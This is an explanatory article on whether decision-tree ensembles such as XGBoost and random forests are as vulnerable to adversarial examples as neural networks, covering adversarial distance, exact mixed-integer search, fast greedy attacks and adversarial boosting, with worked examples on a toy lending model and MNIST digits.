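# Are decision-tree ensembles as vulnerable to adversarial examples as neural networks?

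## Tree ensembles, adversarial distance and the explanations at issue

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images. In a typical example, changes too faint to see cause a network to confidently mislabel a photograph. The usual way to find such changes is to compute how the network's error varies with each pixel, then shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error.

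Unlike neural networks, decision-tree ensembles have an output that stays constant over whole regions of input space and then jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow. *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), describes tree libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM as common in industry and competitive on benchmarks of tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet). Whether small changes fool tree ensembles as easily as they fool neural networks matters to anyone who uses them to filter fraud or malware. It also matters to theory, because two well-known explanations of adversarial examples rely on properties that trees seem to lack.

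### From one tree to an ensemble

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, the threshold, and sends the input left or right. The input ends in a leaf, which holds a score.

Suppose a lender records two features for each applicant, debt as a share of income and the share of past payments missed. Tree A first checks debt. If it is 0.50 or more, the applicant reaches a leaf with score −2. If it is less, a second node checks missed payments and leads to a leaf with score +2 if they are below 0.30, or −1 otherwise. An applicant with debt of 0.48 and missed payments of 0.10 gets +2, and a positive score means approval.

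Each leaf has a leaf box, the region of input space containing all the points that reach that leaf. For the +2 leaf, it is the rectangle with debt below 0.50 and missed payments below 0.30. The sides are parallel to the axes because each node tests a single feature, and the boxes of one tree fill the whole space without overlapping. Training grows the tree from the top down. At each node, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes among the training examples that reach it, since searching over all possible trees would take far too long. A tree that grows far enough can memorise the data by giving every training example its own leaf. This is one reason people combine many trees.

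A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data and chooses each split from a random subset of the features, so the trees make partly different mistakes. If T trees were trained on T independent datasets, averaging would cut the variance of the prediction by a factor of T. Resamples of a single dataset are not independent, so the reduction is smaller, but often still useful.

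Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the combined prediction of the trees before it. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the library that made the method a default choice. Of 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015, 17 used it. When the loss is half the squared error, a leaf's score is the sum of the residuals (target minus current prediction) of the training examples in it, divided by the number of examples plus a constant λ that keeps scores small. For example, three examples with residuals of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 give a score of 1.2/4 = 0.3 when λ = 1. The library then scales down the new tree's scores to leave some error for later trees to correct.

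The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's *prediction*, which training uses to decide how to adjust the trees' summed output. An attacker wants the derivative with respect to the *input*, which boosting does not provide.

We can see why by adding a second tree to the lender's model. Tree B has one node, which gives +3 if missed payments are below 0.15 and −1 otherwise. The applicant's total is now 2 + 3 = +5. If approval is the correct class, this total is the margin, the summed score in favour of the correct class, and the prediction flips when it falls below zero. A forest would divide the total by two, which doesn't change its sign. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, therefore use one definition for both kinds of ensemble, in which the sign of the summed leaf values determines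 the label.

If missed payments stay at 0.10 and debt rises slowly from 0.48, the total stays at +5 until debt reaches 0.50, then drops to +1. The derivative is zero on the flat stretch and undefined at the jump. Which side the threshold value falls on is a convention, and the lender's trees follow XGBoost, which groups it with the values above (*What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?*, 2026). Adding more trees adds more steps, but the sum of the trees is still a step function. Estimating the slope by changing a feature slightly and comparing outputs works no better. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports estimates near zero inside XGBoost's leaves.

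### What counts as small, and who is attacking

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if its distance from x is at most some small ε and the classifier gets it wrong. ε is the budget, the largest perturbation an attacker is allowed. Four norms are commonly used to measure distance. L0 counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 takes their Euclidean length, and L-infinity takes the largest change to any single feature. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 therefore lets an attacker move every feature by up to 0.05 at once.

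The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that flips its prediction, and it depends on the norm. The lender's applicant shows how much:

| Change to the applicant | Tree A | Tree B | Total | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +3 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt to 0.50 | −2 | +3 | +1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Missed payments to 0.15 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
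| Both of these | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| Missed payments to 0.30 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In L-infinity, the nearest input that changes the prediction differs in both features and is at distance 0.05. In L0, the nearest such input differs in only one feature, by a large amount, and is at distance 1. A model's robustness is therefore defined only relative to a norm. For binary features, some norms can be uninformative. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that changing a binary feature always changes it by 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1 however many features change, and L0 is the sensible measure.

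The norm and the budget are parts of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. A malware author's goal, for example, is to make a malicious file pass as harmless, not the reverse. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, while a black-box attacker may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but think a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right for images but is less certain for tabular data, where a change that is tiny in a norm may be one that no real attacker can make.

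The definition also assumes that a small change leaves the true class unchanged, which is not always so. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university with a cut-off grade, where a correct classifier must give opposite answers to two applicants with nearly equal grades. They also ran a verification tool on a published tree ensemble, searching around about 2,200 test inputs, and found 258 with a nearby point that the ensemble labelled differently. In 35 of these cases, the nearby training examples included both labels, so a boundary was to be expected. Another 86 had too few nearby training examples to judge. In the remaining 137, about half the total, the nearby training examples all shared one label, so the flip looks like a fault of the model. A raw count of flips would not separate these cases from the rest.

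Researchers summarise a test set either by reporting the average or median adversarial distance, or by fixing a budget and reporting robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within that budget. For example, if a model misclassifies one of ten test inputs from the start and three others have adversarial distances below 0.1, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 is 60% and its robust error is 40%.

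### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the distance itself

Measuring the distance is harder than defining it, because an attack finds a change that flips the prediction but not necessarily the smallest one. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.20, the adversarial distance is at most 0.20 and may be much less. For the lender's applicant, an attacker who tried changing only missed payments would report 0.20, four times the true L-infinity distance.

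A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. The attack may fail because it cannot obtain useful gradients, even though adversarial examples are close by. This is called gradient masking. In neural networks it is often a side effect of a defence, but tree ensembles have it by construction, so a failed gradient attack on a tree ensemble is hardly evidence of robustness.

Verification gives a lower bound on the adversarial distance by proving that no change below a certain size can flip the prediction. For the lender's model, a crude method is enough, which is to add up the lowest score each tree can give within the budget. With an L-infinity budget of 0.04, debt can reach 0.52 and missed payments 0.14. The lowest score Tree A can then give is −2, and Tree B can only give +3. The total cannot fall below +1, so the adversarial distance is more than 0.04. For larger ensembles, the bound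 is still valid but loose, because the worst leaves of different trees may require contradictory changes.

Exact search either finds the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example or proves that none lies within the budget. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is easy for a single tree. The algorithm computes each leaf's box, measures how far each feature would have to move to enter it, and takes the nearest box with a different label. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

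Adversarial distance is harder to compute for an ensemble than for a single tree. An input ends in one leaf of every tree, and a combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes overlap. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Most are impossible, but it is hard to determine which ones. Kantchelian and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every ensemble. In practice, exact search is often feasible but slow. For one boosted ensemble of 200 trees trained on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues computed a lower bound in 12.6 seconds per image, while exact search took roughly ten minutes.

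The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy. A verifier gives certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs it proves safe, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound and can be far above the true figure.

### The linear explanation

Researchers first guessed that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are extremely nonlinear, and that too little averaging over models and too little regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) might make the problem worse. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, describe the accompanying view that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of misclassified points, which are hard to find by random sampling around an input.

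Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite. Take a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score w·x. Add a perturbation η and the score moves by w·η. If no feature may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice moves each one by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign (or against it, to lower the score). With η = ε sign(w), the shift is

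w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

that is, ε times the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights have average magnitude m, this equals εmn. The largest change to any one feature stays at ε however many features there are, while the effect on the score grows with n.

An image from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If a logistic regression's weights have magnitude 0.05 and each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, the worst-case shift in the score is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. A score of 3 for the correct class, or 95% probability, would fall to −0.92, or about 28%. With ten features and the same weights, the worst-case shift would be 0.05, which would barely change the probability. Random changes of ±0.1 to all 784 pixels also do little harm because they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14.

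One step of this argument needs correcting. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, observe that typical weights shrink as the number of features grows, roughly as one over its square root. The shift therefore still grows, but with the square root of n rather than with n. If the example had four times as many pixels and weights half as large, the shift would double to 7.84, whereas the original formula predicts that it would quadruple.

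Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear that a perturbation computed as if they were linear should still fool them. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. The researchers tested this argument with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by ε according to the sign of the loss's derivative. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier (logistic regression for several classes) misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a maxout network, a type of neural network made of linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%. Averaging gave little protection, since an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole ensemble. This gives some reason to doubt that averaging makes a random forest safe.

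They claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, which leaves room for other causes. They also make the stronger claim that it is the primary cause in neural networks, where any other causes would be secondary.

### The gradient explanation, and why trees test both

The gradient explanation, which is often confused with the linear explanation, holds that vulnerability consists in, or requires, a large derivative of the output with respect to the input. In the precise form given by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the worst-case increase in the loss for a small perturbation budget ε is approximately ε times the size of the loss's gradient. If the budget is measured in the L-infinity norm, the gradient is measured in the L1 norm. In their experiments on neural networks, average gradient size and vulnerability rose and fell together.

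For a linear score, the derivative with respect to x is w, so both accounts give the same ε‖w‖₁. They differ for nonlinear scores. A model with a single feature and a very steep S-shaped response has a huge derivative near its midpoint, so a tiny change there flips the prediction even though the input has only one dimension. The linear explanation works with a modest slope in each feature, as long as there are many features and the slopes persist over the whole distance the input moves.

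Neither account is settled even for neural networks. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist, and the linear account has trouble explaining why attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, work better than attacks that take a single step. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) offers evidence that the number of input dimensions matters, but also that high-dimensional geometry may not be enough by itself.

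Tree ensembles challenge both explanations. A tree's gradient is zero, so the approximation predicts no increase in loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a differentiable classifier. The linear calculation does not obviously apply either, because a tree has no weight vector and raising a feature has no effect until it crosses a threshold. Robust trees would have supported both explanations, but Kantchelian and colleagues found in 2016 that tree ensembles were highly vulnerable. That result looks more like what one would have expected from the old guess about extreme nonlinearity.

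But an ensemble of several hundred trees may have thousands of thresholds, so its output can change in many small steps that together roughly approximate a continuous slope. What we can infer about either explanation from the vulnerability of trees therefore depends on whether the damage comes from one big jump at a single threshold or from many small jumps in the same direction.

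## Handwritten digits: the first exact measurement

The case that tree ensembles are fragile began with handwritten digits. Kantchelian and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on tree ensembles, a genetic algorithm that finds malicious PDF files a detector will miss. Such an attack gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so they set out to compute the exact distance in four norms, for trees and as many other kinds of model as they could. They assumed a white-box attacker who can change any pixel, because they wanted to measure the model's robustness rather than a particular attacker's skill.

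### Why exact search is hard in the worst case

The proof that exact search is NP-complete works by translating any instance of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables with "or". Any variable may be preceded by "not", as in "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂". The task is to find values that make every clause true, or to show that none exist.

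The ensemble has one feature per variable, and any value above 0.5 counts as "true". Each clause becomes a tree with three nodes, one below the other, that each test one of the clause's variables. Only one combination of values makes a clause false, which for the example clause is x₀ false, x₁ true and x₂ false. The path for that combination ends in a leaf whose score is minus the number of clauses in the puzzle, and the other three leaves score +1. The paper's example puzzle has 13 clauses, so that leaf scores −13.

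The outputs of the 13 trees add up to +13 if the values satisfy every clause, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if they break even one. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way of finding such inputs for every ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input takes only one pass through the trees, so the problem is in the class NP.

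In the proof, it is hard to find any input with the other label, however far away, so the choice of norm makes no difference. But the proof concerns ensembles built to encode a puzzle. With a classifier trained on 2s and 6s, any correctly classified image of the other digit is an input with the other label, and only finding the nearest one remains difficult. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles from ordinary training may still be easy to evade in practice, and they developed their exact method in the hope that this was true.

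### Writing the search as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is a problem of minimizing a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian's group expressed the search for the nearest input that changes the ensemble's prediction in this form. General-purpose solvers for such programs have been refined for decades, and the group used an existing commercial one, Gurobi.

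They explain the method on a toy tree with two features, three nodes and four leaves, which score −2, +1, −1 and +2 from left to right. Suppose the root tests whether x₀ < 2, its left child whether x₀ < 1, and its right child whether x₁ < 4. The input to attack, with x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 3, goes left twice and scores −2, so an attacker needs the nearest input that scores zero or more.

The program starts with a *predicate variable* for each test, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Here p₀ is the variable for x₀ < 2, p₁ for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 4. All three equal 1 at the original input. The program can use these variables instead of the feature values because the tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold the input lies.

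Some combinations describe no possible input. A number below 1 is also below 2, so p₁ = 1 with p₀ = 0 is a contradiction, and the constraint

p₁ ≤ p₀

excludes it. If an ensemble tests one feature at fifty thresholds, the program sorts them and chains the fifty variables together in the same way, each no larger than the variable for the next threshold up.

Next come the *leaf variables*, q₁ to q₄, which record where the altered input ends up. Exactly one of them should equal 1:

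q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 1.

They also have to agree with the predicate variables. If the input passes the root's test, it must end in one of the two left-hand leaves, and otherwise in one of the two on the right. Each lower node adds a weaker condition, since it matters only if the input gets there:

q₁ + q₂ = p₀ = 1 − (q₃ + q₄)

q₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − q₂

q₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − q₄

For instance, an input in the second leaf has q₂ = 1, which makes p₀ = 1 and p₁ = 0 but leaves p₂ free. The program declares the leaf variables as real numbers between 0 and 1, because these constraints already force them to be 0 or 1 once the predicate variables are whole numbers. This leaves the solver with fewer yes-or-no choices to search.

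The misclassification constraint says that the score must reach zero:

−2q₁ + q₂ − q₃ + 2q₄ ≥ 0.

What remains is the distance to minimise. An attacker who moves a feature across a threshold has no reason to go any further than the threshold itself, and one who crosses no threshold has no reason to move the feature at all. Each feature therefore has only a few distances worth considering. For x₀ they are 0 (stay below 1), 1 (move to 1) and 2 (move to 2). For x₁ they are 0 and 1. The predicate variables can express the total in any of the norms:

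- L0: (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)
- L1: (1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)
- L2, squared: 3(1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)

The last line contains a 3 because moving x₀ from 1 to 2 raises its squared distance from 1 to 4. For L-infinity, the solver minimises an extra variable b, which must be at least as large as the distance moved along each feature.

Six of the eight combinations of predicate values survive the first constraint, few enough to list:

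| p₀, p₁, p₂ | Nearest such input (x₀, x₁) | Score | L1 distance | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 3) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0, 4) | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (1, 3) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 4) | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (2, 3) | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (2, 4) | +2 | 3 | 5 |

The answer is (1, 3), at distance 1. Raising x₀ further, to 2, would undo the flip, so an attack that tried only large steps along x₀ would miss this point.

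When the attacker has to lower a value past a threshold, there is no smallest step that works. For example, an input with x₀ = 1 fails the test x₀ < 1, but any value below 1 passes, however close. The implementation uses a gap of 0.0001, so the "exact" distances may be slightly off, but by far less than one grey level.

In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables and leaf constraints, and the misclassification constraint adds up the scores of all the trees. The predicate variables link the trees. Two trees that test the same feature at the same threshold share one variable, and the chain for each feature includes the thresholds from all the trees. The crude lower bound from the previous section ignores these links, whereas the program allows only combinations of leaves that a single input can reach. For 1,000 trees of depth 4, the program has up to 15,000 predicate variables and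 up to 16,000 leaf variables.

The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance. Then it picks a variable, fixes it at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and repeats. It can discard any branch whose lower bound is larger than the distance of the best solution found so far with every yes-or-no variable at 0 or 1. Once no branches are left, that solution gives the true adversarial distance, but if the solver is stopped early, it gives only an upper bound.

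The program's formulation matters a good deal. In the paper's first version, from 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues kept the altered feature values as variables. That made the L2 objective quadratic, and the solver hit its one-hour limit every time on the boosted trees. In the published version, they could also solve the L2 case exactly.

### Twos against sixes

The method handles two classes, so the task was to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6. MNIST has 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images of these two digits. Each pixel is one feature, with 256 possible grey levels. Kantchelian and colleagues took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and, for each model, looked for the smallest change to each image that would make the model misclassify it. Because all the models were tested on the same images, none could look robust merely because its harder images had been dropped.

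They compared seven models:

| Model | How it works | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | XGBoost, 1,000 trees of depth up to 4 | Very low | Exact |
| Random forest | Trees trained with the scikit-learn library | Very low | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | Linear score, with weight on relatively few pixels | Clearly higher | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | Linear score, with weight spread over many pixels | Clearly higher | Exact |
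| Convex polytope machine | Each class takes the highest of 30 linear scores, as in a small maxout network | Very low | Exact |
| Neural network | Three hidden layers, then logistic regression | Very low | Upper bounds |
| RBF support vector machine | Weighs an image's similarity to stored training images | Very low | Upper bounds |

The five nonlinear models had similar error rates, so differences in accuracy do not explain the differences in robustness among them. The researchers tuned every model's settings on the test set because they wanted the best possible model of each kind and were not trying to compare accuracies. This tuning makes all the error rates slightly too low.

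The boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust models in all four norms. In the 2015 version, changing 8 of the median image's 784 pixels was enough to make the boosted trees misclassify it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) later retrained boosted trees with the same settings in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. They found average exact distances of 0.064 in L-infinity (about 16 grey levels) and 0.721 in L1 (less than it takes to turn one pixel from black to white).

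The RBF support vector machine appeared hardest to evade. The neural network and the convex polytope machine were about equal, despite their different designs. Of the two logistic regressions, the one with the L1 penalty was considerably easier to fool. Its penalty drives many weights to zero and concentrates the rest on a few pixels, so a small change to those pixels changes the score a lot. Kantchelian and colleagues also cited the boosted trees as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples, because the trees are extremely nonlinear but were still easier to evade than the neural network.

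### How far to trust the ranking

The comparison is most reliable where both distances are exact. On these images, tree ensembles are easier to fool than both logistic regression models and the convex polytope machine, and a better attack could not change that result. A logistic regression makes more mistakes than the trees on ordinary test images but takes a larger change to fool, so accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to robustness even on a task this simple.

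The measurement is less firm for the neural network and the RBF machine. In L1, L2 and L-infinity, the researchers used projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient towards the other class while repeatedly pulling the image back into the allowed region. In L0, they changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values for each. Either method can miss the smallest change that alters the classification and so overestimate the distance. Any such error favours the neural network and the RBF machine in the comparison, since the distances for the trees cannot be too large.

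Kantchelian's doctoral thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, allows a rough estimate of how large the error would have to be to overturn the ranking. According to its abstract, a hardened tree ensemble is five times less susceptible to evasion than ordinary tree ensembles and two times less than the convex polytope machine. That makes the convex polytope machine about two and a half times as robust as ordinary trees, and the thesis puts the neural network level with it. The abstract names no norm, but the hardened model did better only in L0, so the figures presumably refer to L0. The attack on the network would therefore have to change about two and a half times as many pixels as necessary before the network and the trees changed places. A search that changes one pixel at a time can miss the best combination of pixels, but missing it by that much on a typical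 image seems unlikely for such a small network, though nobody has ruled it out.

The RBF machine's first place is more doubtful because some of its apparent robustness could be gradient masking. Its similarity function flattens out for images far from the stored ones, and gradient descent works poorly where the function is flat. Kantchelian and colleagues say only that it is "apparently" the hardest model to evade.

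The ranking comes from one task with two classes, and the neural network was small even for its time. In the 2015 version, its hidden layers had 40, 30 and 20 units, for about 33,000 weights in all, and it had no convolutions, which most image classifiers use to detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture. The experiment is therefore too narrow to show that trees are more fragile than neural networks in general. The exact distances are enough to show that an accurate tree ensemble can have adversarial examples very close to nearly every input.

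The ICML reviewers of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues raised the same worry about scope. In one reviewer's experience, boosted trees trained on images use only a few of the pixels, and any classifier that relies on few features should be easy to fool, whether or not it is linear. The L1-penalised regression fits this idea, and so does the RBF machine, which compares whole images and so relies on all the pixels. If the reviewer is right, the fragility comes from how training picks features on this kind of data, and trees might do much better on a small table where every column contributes. The reviewer suggested testing this on a dataset of German credit applicants. Digits alone cannot show whether the explanation is correct, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and a tree has little reason to use all of them.

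### A faster attack: symbolic prediction

Exact search is too slow for a defence that needs millions of adversarial examples, so Kantchelian and colleagues designed an approximate attack. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and stops when it reaches a set limit on the number of features changed.

Altering each feature in turn and rerunning the whole ensemble would find the best change, but with 784 pixels and 1,000 trees of depth 4, this takes about 3 million node tests for every step size the attacker wants to try. The paper's shortcut, *symbolic prediction*, relies on the fact that an input passes through only a few nodes of each tree. If only one feature changes and none of those nodes test it, the tree's output stays the same. So the algorithm follows the input's path through each tree once. At each node,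 it also works out where the input would end up if that node's feature changed enough to send it the other way, and attributes the difference in score to that feature. By the formula in the 2015 version, the number of steps grows with the number of trees times the square of their depth, plus the number of features, which comes to about 17,000 here.

The lender's model from the previous section shows how the attack chooses which feature to change. The applicant has debt of 0.48, missed payments of 0.10 and a total score of +5. On the applicant's path through Tree A, debt crossing 0.50 would change the tree's score from +2 to −2, a drop of 4, and missed payments crossing 0.30 would change it from +2 to −1, a drop of 3. In Tree B, missed payments crossing 0.15 would change the score from +3 to −1, a drop of 4. Raising debt can therefore lower the total by 4, while raising missed payments to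 0.30 lowers it by 3 + 4 = 7. The attack chooses missed payments, the total drops to −2, and the application fails after a change to one feature.

In this case the greedy choice is also the best one in L0, but that isn't always true. If two features lower the score only when both change, the greedy attack skips them because changing either one alone doesn't help. The attack is much faster than exact search, though. On the hardened models of the 2015 version, it found a good adversarial example in under a second, while exact search could take hours.

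### Adversarial boosting and where it failed

Adversarial boosting uses this attack during training. Before each new tree, the attack changes up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to lower the current ensemble's margin as far as it can. Kantchelian and colleagues chose 28, the number of pixels along the image's diagonal, because changing that few cannot turn a 2 into something a person would read as a 6. The next tree trains on both the original and altered images, all with their correct labels, so it also corrects the ensemble's errors on the altered ones. The next round replaces the altered images with new ones generated against the updated ensemble.

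After 1,000 rounds the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images, though never on more than 24,000 training images at once. Its trees needed a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. At that depth, the model was slightly more accurate on the test set than the ordinary boosted trees.

The hardened model had a larger reported L0 distance than even the RBF machine, but neither distance is exact, which weakens the comparison. The solver was still opening new branches on the hardened model after a day on a six-core computer, so the researchers gave it the fast attack's solution as a starting point, let it run for an hour and reported the best change it had found. That result is only an upper bound. It could be large because the model's adversarial examples are far away or because the solver had not yet found closer ones.

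The 2015 version, which used a related procedure, gives better evidence that the hardening worked. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a complete ensemble, attacked it by changing up to 10 pixels per image, added the altered images to the training set and trained a new ensemble from scratch. They repeated this 60 times and ended with more than 700,000 altered images. The first few rounds made the model more fragile, but by the end the median number of pixels an attacker had to change, measured by exact search, had risen from 8 to 30.

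In the other three norms, L1, L2 and L-infinity, the hardened model had clearly smaller adversarial distances than the undefended boosted trees in both versions of the experiment. The defence therefore hindered an attacker who could alter only a few pixels but helped one who could make slight changes across the whole image. The researchers left open whether one model could resist all four kinds of change.

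Three years later, Chen and colleagues suggested that the way boosting builds an ensemble "may explain" the failure, though they ran no experiment to isolate this cause. Boosting never revises a tree after adding it. The first trees are trained when there is little of a model to attack, and adversarial examples from later rounds can influence only later trees. The early, undefended trees stay in the final model and may be its weak point. Adversarial training of a neural network avoids this problem because each new batch of adversarial examples can adjust all of the network's weights.

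The 2015 procedure is close to that experiment, and its results count against the diagnosis. From the second round on, every tree in each new ensemble trained on altered images from the start, so the final model had no undefended early trees. Its distances in L1, L2 and L-infinity were still smaller than the original model's. A weaker form of the diagnosis could still hold, because the early trees trained on images altered to fool earlier ensembles, not their own. The diagnosis also doesn't easily explain the success in L0, where the ensemble contained the same early trees and later trees made up for them.

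A simpler explanation is that the model learned to resist the attack it trained against, which made large changes to a few pixels. A model can resist such changes by relying on many pixels, so that no small group of them determines its prediction. But nothing in the training discouraged it from placing its thresholds close to the brightness values of ordinary images, where slight changes to many pixels would cross many thresholds at once. The published tests do not show whether this happened, but it would explain why fooling the model required changing more pixels but changing each one less.

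## How small changes add up without a gradient

The hardened digit classifier may have failed because slight changes to many pixels crossed many thresholds at once. This kind of failure is easier to trace in models small enough to work out by hand than in an ensemble of a thousand trees.

### A single tree

Chen and colleagues compute the leaf boxes of a tree from the top down. The root's box is the whole input space. Each node passes its box to both children, cut in two at the node's threshold, so every leaf ends up with one interval per feature. If a leaf's interval for some feature runs from l to r and the input has the value x, the feature must move by

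- 0 if x already lies in the interval,
- l − x if x lies below it,
- x − r if x lies above it.

The distance to the box is the norm of this list of moves, and the adversarial distance is the distance to the nearest box with a different label.

The lender's two trees make a convenient example, because one larger tree can make exactly the same decisions. It first tests whether debt is below 0.50. If so, it approves applicants with missed payments below 0.30, and otherwise only those with missed payments below 0.15. For the applicant with debt of 0.48 and missed payments of 0.10, the four boxes are:

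| Leaf box | Decision | Move in debt | Move in missed payments | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt below 0.50, missed below 0.30 | Approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt below 0.50, missed 0.30 or more | Refuse | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Debt 0.50 or more, missed below 0.15 | Approve | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Debt 0.50 or more, missed 0.15 or more | Refuse | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The closest other box is 0.02 away, but applicants in it are approved too. The nearest box where applicants are refused is 0.05 away, the same distance as for the two-tree ensemble.

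Measuring every box takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Chen and colleagues also give a faster version that goes through the tree once and keeps a running distance. At each node, following the branch the input would take leaves the distance unchanged. The other branch requires the feature to reach the threshold, so the running distance becomes the larger of that gap and its previous value. The time then depends only on the number of nodes. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that measuring the boxes works in every norm, because the nearest point of a box is always reached by moving each feature only as far as needed to enter the box.

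Small changes have little room to add up in a single tree. A leaf six levels down has at most six tests above it, so reaching it requires changing at most six features, and the prediction flips because one leaf's score replaces another's. An ensemble can be rewritten as a single tree without this limit, but that tree can be enormous. For example, a hundred one-split trees on a hundred different features divide the input space into 2^100 boxes.

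### Boosted stumps

A decision stump is a tree with a single split. Ensembles of stumps are the simplest models in which many small changes can combine. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) found in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that the worst case for these ensembles under L-infinity perturbations is easy to compute exactly.

Each stump looks at one feature, so we can group the stumps by feature and write the ensemble's score as

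F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

where g_k is the sum of all stumps that test feature k. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the margin is yF(x). An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε wants to make it as small as possible. The budget allows every feature to move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can treat each feature separately:

lowest margin = Σₖ (lowest value of y·gₖ(xₖ + δₖ) with |δₖ| ≤ ε).

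The search over 784 pixels splits into 784 one-dimensional searches, one for each pixel. Each g_k is a step function, so it is enough to try one point on each flat stretch within the allowed perturbation range.

Suppose a feature has the value 0.40, the budget is 0.10, and three stumps test the feature. Going below 0.35 lowers the margin by 0.2, reaching 0.43 lowers it by 0.3, and reaching 0.46 raises it by 0.5. The attacker should stop at 0.43, because going on to 0.50 would cross both upper thresholds and leave the margin 0.2 higher than at the start, which helps the correct class. Against a linear model, it is always best to use the full budget on every feature.

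The slowest step is sorting the thresholds so that a running total can cover each feature in one pass, so the time for T stumps grows as T log T. If the lowest margin is above zero, no adversarial example exists within the budget, and if it is below zero, the chosen moves produce one.

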